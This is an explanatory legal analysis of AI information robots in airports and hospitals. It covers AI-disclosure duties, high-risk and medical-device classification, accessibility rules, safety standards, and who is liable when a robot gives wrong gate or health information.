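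The Act makes an exception if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The exception is more likely to apply to a robot with visible mechanical parts than to one with a lifelike face or voice. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts as an example of an obvious case.

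The supplier of a humanoid robot in a terminal probably can't use this exception, because it has to consider everyone who is likely to meet the robot. According to the European Commission, the exception doesn't apply if the people using a system include children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities for whom its nature is less obvious. Airports and hospitals serve all three groups. Visitors can see that the robot is a machine, but they can't tell from its appearance whether its words come from a language model or from a remote operator, as they do with ANA's newme robots.

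A spoken sentence at the start, such as "I am an AI-powered assistant", takes about two seconds and is probably enough disclosure for a question about a gate. AKOS considers "I am a digital assistant" too vague, and a distinctive tone is not enough by itself. For health advice, the Commission also expects reminders during the conversation. The robot must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

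The duty applies to each person, so a robot that greets one traveller and answers the next without a greeting may break the rule. A permanent sign on the robot's body is a useful backup, but people who can't see or read it still need the spoken notice.

Deployers have a separate duty to tell people when a system recognises their emotions. This could affect robots like the one in Enschede, which copied patients' expressions of fear and anger. The Act distinguishes between detecting an expression, such as a smile, and inferring an emotion from it. A robot that only mirrors a frown may therefore fall outside the rule, but the rule would cover one that infers that a patient is afraid and changes its answer.

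### Which dates moved in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI still applies from its original date.

| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
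| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk products under Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Machine-readable marks help software detect generated sound, text and images, but they can't replace the spoken notice because they are no use to a traveller in a terminal.

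A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. For robots, it is hard to decide what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model can alter every answer without changing the robot's body, so a supplier would be unwise to assume that only hardware changes count. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. In the original Act, that date applied to systems already on the market.

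### When a hospital robot is high-risk

A robot can become high-risk in two ways, the first of which is through its use. Annex III of the Act contains a closed list of high-risk uses, and only a few could apply to an information robot. The most relevant is the triage of emergency patients, or deciding how urgently each one needs care. The list also includes emotion recognition and some forms of biometric identification. It does not include giving directions to radiology or providing flight times.

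According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class. A supplier also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting up the software. If one program asks about symptoms and another ranks the patients, the Commission assesses the two together.

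A robot that explains where to register in an emergency department's waiting room is therefore not high-risk on this ground, but it would be if it also asked patients about their symptoms and ranked them by urgency. An outpatient robot that calls a nurse when someone mentions chest pain is a less clear case, because it looks for emergencies but doesn't decide who gets treated first. A hospital should get the supplier's classification and the reasons for it in writing.

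The second way is through product law. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The 2026 amendments made this less likely for ordinary information robots in three ways:

- Software used only for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
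- An independent assessment that concerns only radio interference does not make a product high-risk, so a robot's Wi-Fi is unlikely to do so.
- Machinery moved to a part of the Act where most high-risk rules don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

In a robot that drives around an airport terminal, the software that stops it from hitting people is a safety component. The software that tells passengers which gate to go to normally isn't, because a wrong answer wastes time and money but rarely endangers anyone's health.

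Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and their suppliers to state that level in the instructions. The Act doesn't set a figure or a single way to calculate it. The Shenzhen guide robot scored 92 or 45 per cent depending on which conversations were counted, so a hospital should ask the supplier which ones it included.

### When a health answer makes the robot a medical device

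Medical-device law is the main body of law under which someone other than the supplier might check a robot's health answers before patients hear them. It applies only if the robot's software counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what the supplier intends the software to do.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease in an individual. Sales material counts as evidence of that intention, as do the instructions for use. If a brochure promises that the robot "tells patients what their results mean", describing it as a directory in the manual is unlikely to exempt it. Software that only stores, transmits or searches for general information is not a medical device.

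US law uses a similar test, but regulators can also infer the intended use from the product's design and how the company sells it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore has more reason to look at the answers a robot gives. The law excludes software for administrative work such as appointment scheduling. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on this second exclusion in January 2026, but the exclusion still doesn't cover software that advises patients.

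Three questions from an outpatient hall show where the boundary probably lies.

| Question | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| "What is a hernia?" | Not a device if the robot gives general information from a leaflet | Not a device, because this is general patient education |
| "Which clinic do I need for a numb hand?" | Probably a device if the software assesses the patient's symptoms | Possibly a device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
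| "My blood sugar is 180, what does it mean?" | Probably a device if the robot interprets the result for this patient | Probably a device for the same reason |

The second question is the hardest to classify. A fixed list that matches numbness to neurology is a directory, but a program that uses questions about the patient's age, face and speech to choose between neurology and the emergency department is assessing a possible stroke. In its 2022 policy on device software, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for questionnaires that use symptoms to recommend a type of health facility. A robot that chooses a department does something similar, but the policy covers lower-risk software, and missing a stroke is a serious risk.

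If the robot answers the blood sugar question by showing every patient the same published thresholds and telling them to see a nurse, it is giving general education. If it asks about pregnancy, diabetes and the last meal and then picks the threshold that applies, it is interpreting a personal result, and the supplier may need approval before offering this.

Under the EU's Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale, must check most devices in Class IIa or above. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports lawyer Nils Lölfing's view that AI devices in these classes are generally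 also high-risk under the AI Act, while simple Class I devices are not.

Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, takes the stricter view that makers of Class I software can't avoid high-risk status by self-certifying. Lölfing's reading seems closer to the Act, which makes independent assessment a condition for high-risk status. The dispute may not last, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to handle AI requirements within the normal approval of medical devices.

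These rules give suppliers a reason to describe their robots narrowly, because a supplier that sells a robot only for giving directions avoids the cost of clinical evidence. But the robot's language model can still answer the question about blood sugar if nothing stops it, and patients then get medical interpretations that nobody has assessed. The hospital can prevent this by having ordinary code detect such questions and pass them to a nurse, and by testing whether the code works before patients use the robot.

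### Clinical and administrative messages in California

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. They must tell patients in the message that AI generated it and how to reach a human. In audio interactions, they must give the notice at both the start and the end.

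The law defines clinical information as information about a patient's health status, which excludes administrative matters such as appointments and bills. A notice is therefore required for "Your scan shows a small fracture" but not for "Your scan is at 10:40 on floor 3." Some replies are harder to classify. Telling a patient to fast before a blood test is part of arranging the appointment, but if the patient has diabetes, the robot may also have to explain whether it is safe to skip a meal. Similarly, the answer to "What is a hernia?" concerns a patient's health status only if the visitor says he has one.

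A hospital could use software to sort every reply into clinical or administrative, but the sorting would sometimes be wrong. Giving the notice in every conversation is simpler and takes a few seconds. The notice at the end is harder to deliver because many visitors walk away as soon as they have their answer. A robot could instead give it directly after each clinical reply.

AB 3030 doesn't require the notice if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. A nurse working as a remote operator could do this before the robot speaks. No other part of the law encourages anyone to check the content, and a hospital that gives the notice doesn't have to have its messages reviewed.

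AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers and deployers from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely suggest that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional. A hospital shouldn't call its robot "Dr. Maya" or have it say "as your nurse". The law covers wording, so it is less clear whether a costume alone, such as the white medical gown on the robot in Nanjing, would break it.

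Since January 2026, Texas has gone further on disclosure by requiring state and local government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, even when this is obvious. A robot at a city-owned airport would probably need a notice under this law.

### What deaf and blind visitors must be offered

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers interactive self-service terminals that provide information about certain services, including air and rail travel. The Act doesn't mention robots, but a robot that answers questions about flights in an airport does the same job as an information kiosk, and its physical form is a weak reason to treat it differently. A deployer should therefore assume that the Act applies.

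The Act does not cover healthcare services, so these terminal rules probably do not apply to hospital robots. Public hospitals in the EU must still normally include accessibility in their specifications when they buy equipment for people to use, and national disability laws may require more.

| Visitor | What the Act requires of a terminal | How a robot could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf | An alternative to sound and to spoken input | Show every reply as text and let the visitor type or tap a question |
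| Uses a hearing aid | Sound that works with hearing technology | Send the speech to the hearing aid, for example through an induction loop |
| Blind | Speech output, use of a personal headset and controls that can be found by touch | Describe every map and gesture in words, and fit a headphone socket and raised buttons |
| Needs more time | A warning before a time limit, and a way to extend it | Ask whether the visitor is still there before clearing the conversation |

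A robot that speaks is not necessarily accessible to blind people. They have to find it first, and they can't follow a reply such as "go that way" given with a pointing arm. Deaf visitors can't hear the answers of a robot that has no screen to display them. Written text may also be hard to follow for someone whose first language is a signed one, and the Act doesn't specifically require sign language.

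In the United States, airlines and airports must make at least a quarter of the automated kiosks at each location accessible. The requirements include speech output, headphone connections and controls that people can use by touch. The rule defines a kiosk as a self-service transaction machine for flight-related services, so it may not cover a robot that only answers questions, though it would cover one that prints boarding passes.

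US rules also require airlines to give passengers with impaired hearing or vision, if they ask for help, prompt access to the same information about delays, gates and connections as other passengers receive. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires airports and hospitals to communicate effectively with disabled people, and a 2024 federal rule applies a similar duty to kiosks in hospitals that receive federal health funding. A nearby staffed desk can help a hospital comply, but if the robot has replaced the desk, deaf patients may have nowhere else to get help.

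All these rules concern access to a robot's answers, not their accuracy. If a robot gives the wrong gate both in speech and in large text on its screen, deaf and hearing travellers are both misinformed.

### Robot standards

Technical standards are usually voluntary, although buyers can require them in contracts and regulators can refer to them. Five are relevant to information robots.

| Standard | Main subject | What it offers on information |
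|---|---|---|
| UL 3300 (2024) | Electrical, fire and mechanical safety of service, communication and information robots | Instructions and warnings for using the robot safely |
| ISO 13482 (2014; its revision extends to service robots generally) | Physical safety of personal care robots | Treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard |
| ISO 31101 (2023) | Safety management by organisations that provide services with robots | A process that a deployer could extend to wrong answers |
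| BS 8611 (2023) | Ethical risks of robots | Includes deception and misplaced trust among the risks |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Transparency of autonomous systems | Levels for explaining and recording what a system did |

UL 3300 has "information" in its title because it covers robots that provide information. To certify a robot, a laboratory checks whether it might catch fire, tip over or crush a finger. The laboratory doesn't test the robot's answers, so the certificate isn't evidence for a supplier's claim of "trusted answers", even if the supplier displays the two together.

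ISO 13482 comes a little closer to covering wrong answers because it lists incorrect decisions as a hazard. A guide robot makes an incorrect decision if it leads a blind patient towards a staircase, and arguably also if it tells him to walk there alone. But the standard deals with injuries from robots' physical actions, so a supplier could meet it without testing any spoken replies.

ISO 31101 may be more useful to a hospital because it applies to the organisation running the service. It requires the organisation to identify risks, train staff and respond to incidents. The hospital could add "robot reassures a patient who needs urgent care" to its list of risks and handle each occurrence as an incident, as it would a collision.

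BS 8611 is guidance, so a robot can't pass or fail it. It deals more directly than the other standards with people trusting robots too much, and it would give a deployer reason to question putting a reassuring face on a robot whose accuracy is unknown.

Alan Winfield, who helped propose the flight recorder for robots, led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a standard that sets levels of transparency for different kinds of people, including users and accident investigators. At one level, a user can ask the system to explain what it has just done. For an information robot, this explanation should come from the robot's log rather than its language model. A high level of transparency gives an investigator a much better chance of finding out why a robot gave a wrong answer, though it does not prevent wrong answers.

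None of the five sets a maximum rate of wrong answers. A deployer that wants a limit has to write it into the purchase contract, for example by requiring the robot to answer 179 gate questions without a mistake. The contract should also require the supplier to announce every change of language model in advance, so the deployer can repeat the test.

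## Who is liable when the information is wrong

Suppose an airport robot tells a traveller that her flight leaves from gate B15 when it leaves from B18, and she reaches the right gate after the doors have closed. She pays $420 for a seat the next morning and $180 for a hotel. Whether she can recover the $600, and from whom, depends mostly on why the robot was wrong and what she can prove.

The airport, the airline, the robot maker and the companies that supply the robot's language model and flight data all contributed to that answer. The traveller has a contract only with the airline and has probably never heard of the suppliers.

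### Five causes of the same missed flight

| What happened | Who is mainly at fault | Who else may be |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard number: she asked about flight 2115, and the software looked up flight 2150, which leaves from B15 | The robot maker, if the robot never repeated the flight number | The airport, if it put the robot under a loudspeaker without testing it there |
| Late feed: the flight moved from B15 to B18 at 13:41, but the robot's feed had stopped at 13:20 | The data supplier | The robot maker, if the software didn't check the age of its data |
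| Invented detail: the record had no gate yet, and the language model filled in B15 | The robot maker, for giving the model an empty field | The model supplier, if it had promised that this wouldn't happen |
| Outdated map: the robot gave B18, but its route led to a corridor that had closed that morning | The airport, which closed the corridor | The map supplier, if the airport had reported the closure |
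| Ignored handover: the robot told her to wait for a clerk, who accepted the request but never came | The clerk, whose employer usually pays | The airport's managers, if the clerk also had three other robots and a queue to deal with |

The airline is at fault if it moved the flight and told the airport too late. In that case the feed, the software and the model may all have worked correctly.

Being at fault here means taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have in the same position. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published a statement on how English law deals with harm from AI (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement doesn't bind judges, but they are likely to consider it, according to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the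 law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses it couldn't foresee. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the maker of a narrow application is more exposed to liability. In the case of the invented gate, the model's developer doesn't know that a flight record with an empty gate field will reach its model, but the robot maker can expect this and have its software check for it.

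If a human clerk carelessly says "B15", the employer is normally liable, however careful it was, because employers answer for their staff's negligence at work. The taskforce concludes that nobody can be liable in this way for an AI, since it isn't a legal person. The traveller therefore has to show that a person or company was careless in choosing, building, testing or running the robot. If an airport replaces a clerk with a robot that makes the same mistakes, the traveller's claim may become harder to win.

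Often two parties are careless at once. If the feed stopped and the software didn't check the age of its data, more care by either supplier would have got the passenger to the gate, so both caused the loss. If both owed her a duty, English law lets her claim her full $600 loss from either one, and the suppliers then divide it between themselves. In many American states, a defendant pays only its own share in at least some cases.

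### Negligent misstatement

The usual claim for money lost through careless information is negligent misstatement, which North American courts call negligent misrepresentation. It has five elements.

| What she must prove | How it applies to the missed flight |
|---|---|
| The defendant owed her a duty of care | Fairly easy against an airline that runs a robot for its own passengers, harder against an airport |
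| The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The flight left from B18 |
| The defendant was careless in giving it | A wrong gate doesn't prove this by itself |
| She reasonably relied on it | She walked to B15, and the robot was there to answer such questions |
| Her reliance caused the loss | She would otherwise have reached B18 in time |

Judges are wary of imposing liability for purely financial losses caused by careless statements, because a statement can reach any number of people. The case for a duty of care is stronger for an information robot than for most sources, because the robot gives each answer to one person, about one flight, and the airport installed it so that people would act on its answers.

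The statement also has to come from a person or an organisation. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as a business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. An airport that puts a robot at its information desk would struggle to argue that the robot's answers are someone else's.

A publicly owned airport may have a different defence. California law makes public bodies liable only where a statute provides for it, and protects them from claims over their employees' misrepresentations. If José, the robot at San José's city-owned airport, gives a traveller the wrong gate, she might therefore have to claim against the robot's maker, IntBot, with which she has no contract.

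Most claims will probably depend on whether the operator was careless. Suppose an airport tested its robot on 283 gate questions, found one mistake and monitored the feed every day. The robot would still occasionally give a wrong gate, but a traveller it misdirected might have no claim, because the airport had taken reasonable care. An airport that never tested the robot's answers would be much easier to sue.

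Timing matters too. If she had four minutes left when she asked, and B18 was six minutes away, she would have missed the flight whatever the robot told her.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the five elements to a chatbot on an airline's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares the same day. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued.

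The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not apply after travel. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied on 17 November, but the airline refused. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Press reports often attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline itself. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from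 a fixed page or a chatbot.

Rivers also rejected Air Canada's argument about the link because the airline hadn't explained why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave Rivers a copy.

He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (By the decision's own figures for fares and taxes, the damages should have been $670.88. Two of its sums are $10 out.)

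The decision has little legal authority because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts. Rivers decided the case from written evidence, with no lawyer for Moffatt and an employee representing the airline. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The finding of carelessness takes up one paragraph, and Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was. A court that saw records of thorough testing might decide differently.

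Rivers's reasoning would help the traveller most if an airline ran the robot. The airport or airline could reply that a correct departure board hung 20 metres away. This argument is somewhat better than Air Canada's argument about its link, because travellers know that gates change and boards show the changes.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. It promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he proved that it was, it suggested that he sue for compensation at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan.

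The court dismissed Liang's claim in January 2026, and the judgment is now final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. The chatbot had no authority to make a binding promise. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault and concrete harm. Under that approach, the traveller to Denver has receipts as evidence of harm but would still have to prove fault.

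Two other rulings concern reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters couldn't show any damage. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, liable for Grok's false claim that a German association received government money. The source for the Hamburg case is OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a machine-written summary, so the details may be wrong.

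In both reputation cases, the person who sued was the subject of the false statement. The traveller, like Moffatt, received the wrong information herself, so Moffatt's case is closer to hers, even though a low-level tribunal decided it. No published ruling seems to concern a robot that misdirected a visitor.

### Why wrong information is rarely a defective product

Under product liability, a traveller would not have to prove carelessness, because a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. But courts have mostly refused to treat wrong information as a defect.

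On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper column advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product. The judges regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as only its medium, so the error wasn't a characteristic of the newspaper itself. The reader could still bring other claims, such as one based on fault.

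American courts have reached the same result for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability applies to tangible things, and said that extending it to ideas could stop people from sharing them. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

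Aeronautical charts are an exception, as courts treated them as products in two cases. The California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985) concerned a jet that crashed on a snowy night in 1972, and a chart that left out the highest ground near the airport. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co* describes a crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The chart's figures were correct, but two of its drawings seemed to have the same scale but didn't.

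The same mapmaker lost again in *Brocklesby v. United States*, where it argued that it had accurately republished a government procedure. The court replied that the company had turned the procedure's text into a picture, and that it could have detected the error and asked for a correction.

In the mushroom case, the Ninth Circuit compared a chart to a compass, which can injure someone by leading them over a cliff. It said software that fails to produce its intended result might be similar, but the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass.

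An information robot resembles a chart when it turns a flight record into "Gate B18" or draws a route, and a book when it explains what a hernia is. *Brocklesby* would make it harder for a robot maker to avoid liability by blaming the airport's data. But the chart cases arose from plane crashes, and American product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, so the traveller couldn't use it to recover her fare even if a court treated the robot as a chart.

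### What Directive 2024/2853 changes

EU countries must bring new product liability rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

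The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to robots already in use. But the Directive treats a product that has been substantially modified through a software update as new, so replacing the language model might bring an old robot under the new rules.

A live data feed can count as part of the robot. The Directive's preamble gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. Another company's service can qualify if the manufacturer has agreed to connect it. A robot maker could therefore be liable for a flight feed that it doesn't run, even if the feed became defective after the sale.

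A deployer isn't normally liable under the Directive, but an airport that puts its own name on the robot and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer.

Information itself is still not a product, and the preamble gives the content of e-books as an example of what the rules exclude. It is unclear how courts will treat a robot's spoken answer. If a faulty feed makes the robot give wrong directions, the defect seems to be in the product. If the robot correctly reads out a leaflet that contains a mistake, the reasoning in *Krone* probably still applies.

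A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety the public can expect. A robot that gives the wrong gate works badly but usually endangers nobody. Once a defect is proved, liability also depends on the type of loss, as the table shows.

| What happens | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| She walks to B15 and misses her flight | No, because the loss is purely financial |
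| The robot sends her down an unsafe staircase, she breaks an ankle and she misses her flight | Yes for the injury, and probably for the fare as a result of it |
| The robot drives into her bag and breaks a laptop that she also uses at home | Yes |
| It breaks a laptop that she uses only for work | No |
| It gives her booking details to a stranger | No, though she may have a claim under the GDPR |

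Under strict liability, a passenger sent to the wrong gate may recover her fare if she also breaks an ankle, but not if she is unhurt. This will seem arbitrary to her, but it limits the maker's liability. A robot maker can roughly estimate how many people its product might injure, but the financial losses from one wrong gate are harder to predict, because they could include a missed cruise or a lost business deal. The passenger can still sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law.

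The United Kingdom still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which typically covers AI only as part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The Act can therefore cover a robot that runs a language model, but generally not the same model on the airport's website. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rules.

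### Wrong advice in a hospital

Suppose the robot is in a hospital, and a man with diabetes who has been vomiting asks about a blood sugar reading of 180. The robot tells him this is common after eating, so he goes home, and an ambulance brings him back the next day with ketoacidosis. The possible causes are much the same. The robot may have misheard him, the hospital may have approved an outdated leaflet, the model may have invented the reassurance, or a nurse may have ignored an alert.

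A hospital would find it hard to deny that it owed a duty to a patient misled by its robot, because a robot answering questions in a waiting room does the same job as a receptionist. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that a hospital must take reasonable care not to give patients misleading information, and that this duty covers receptionists as well as clinical staff.

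Hospitals also have a non-delegable duty to keep patients safe, which means they can't pass it on to a contractor. According to A&O Shearman, an NHS trust could therefore be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the supplier. It is less certain how far this duty extends to a robot that answers questions in a lobby.

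Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the Bolam test still applies to staff. Under this test, clinicians are not negligent if they acted as a responsible body of their profession would have. A nurse who left an alert unanswered to resuscitate another patient would probably not be negligent.

Product liability is more promising for this patient than for the traveller, because the patient was injured. The supplier could still cite *Krone* and argue that its robot only passed on health information. That argument would be weaker if the robot failed to call a nurse. Under the Directive, courts must consider any failure by a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, to do so, and an emergency alert has the same purpose.

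The patient also has to show that the delay made him worse. He already had ketoacidosis when he reached the robot, so the claim covers only the harm that earlier treatment would have prevented.

### Disclaimers and the listener's own carelessness

A sign that reads "This robot may make mistakes" gives the deployer limited protection. The taskforce thinks that a provider is less likely to count as making a statement if it clearly presents the output as AI-generated and unreviewed. But British consumer law doesn't let a business use a notice to avoid liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and a notice limiting liability for other losses has to be fair. The duty to disclose the use of AI applies separately.

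Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* points out that a human who gives detailed medical or legal advice for a fee could hardly eliminate her duty with a general disclaimer. A hospital that lets its robot interpret blood tests is in a similar position, although the advice is free. Under the Directive, a contract can't exclude liability to an injured person, and a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

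A warning can still reduce what a deployer pays if it tells people what to do. Suppose the robot added, "Please check the board near security," and the traveller walked past it. A court could find that her own carelessness contributed to the loss (contributory negligence). If the court put a quarter of the responsibility on her, she would get $450 of her $600. If she had read "B18" on the board and still gone to B15, the court might find her reliance on the robot unreasonable and award nothing.

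Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it has serious hazards which another route would avoid. Unlike that driver, few travellers know enough about their gate to recognise a wrong answer. Courts are also less likely to find contributory negligence in private users of AI than in businesses, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

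### Proving what the robot said

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the traveller has only her memory of a spoken one. The airport may reply that the robot said "B18" and she misheard. She has to persuade the court that her version is more likely than not to be true.

If a passenger misses her flight because a robot gave her wrong information, her best evidence is the robot's log, which the airport or its suppliers hold and may soon delete. She should note the time, photograph any text on the screen and write to the airport the same day to ask it to keep the log. A receipt for the new ticket proves what she paid but not why she missed the flight.

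Failing to keep records can also hurt the side that should have kept them. The taskforce thinks English courts may draw inferences from missing records, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant's failure to keep information caused the uncertainty. Similarly, when Air Canada gave no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, Rivers assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

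The Directive makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. A traveller who has only missed a flight can't use these rules, because the Directive doesn't cover her loss.

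### Contracts that shift the cost

Suppose the airport pays the traveller $600 and tries to recover it from the data supplier whose feed stopped. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most such disputes. The airport's contract may include an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses) or a cap on what the supplier has to pay. If it includes neither, the airport has to show that the supplier broke another promise, such as to send each gate change within a minute.

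Companies in the middle of the supply chain face the greatest risk of bearing the cost of a wrong answer. A robot maker may have promised the airport accurate answers while renting a language model on terms that exclude responsibility for accuracy. If the model gives a wrong gate number, the robot maker has to compensate the airport and can't recover the money from the model's supplier. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle".

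These contracts don't bind the traveller, who never signed them. The Directive allows a robot maker to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company for injury compensation, but the injured person can still claim the full amount from either company.

Claims alone give a deployer little reason to prevent such errors. In the earlier illustration, an airport robot gave five wrong gate answers a day. If one in ten made somebody miss a flight, about 180 people a year would lose a total of roughly $110,000. If only one in twenty of them claimed successfully, the airport and its suppliers would pay about $5,500 a year, which might be less than repairing the feed would cost.

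### Whether anyone is to blame

A court can decide who pays without deciding whether anyone deserves moral blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on its training and experience, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control it. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

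People can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting each result. The invented gate looks like a responsibility gap because no engineer chose B15 or could have predicted it, but the robot maker knew that language models sometimes fill in missing facts and passed the empty field to one anyway. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson similarly argued that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, so more complex technology doesn't make one inevitable.

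Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate several problems that Matthias treats as one, including who is culpable, who can explain what happened, and who has a duty to prevent it. An airport can name a person to investigate wrong answers and reply to complaints, even when nobody was culpable.

These replies seem right in most cases where a robot gives the wrong gate, since somebody usually skipped a check. They are less convincing when everyone was careful and the robot still got one gate in a thousand wrong. The traveller who got that answer may have nobody to blame. The same could happen with a careful human clerk, although the clerk could feel sorry about the mistake.

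People may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the system. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

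The airport clerk who ignored the handover is in this position. The log shows who accepted the request and when, and that nobody came. It probably doesn't show that a manager had given the clerk four robots to cover during a fog delay. An investigator who reads only the log will blame the clerk, so the evidence should also include the staffing rota.

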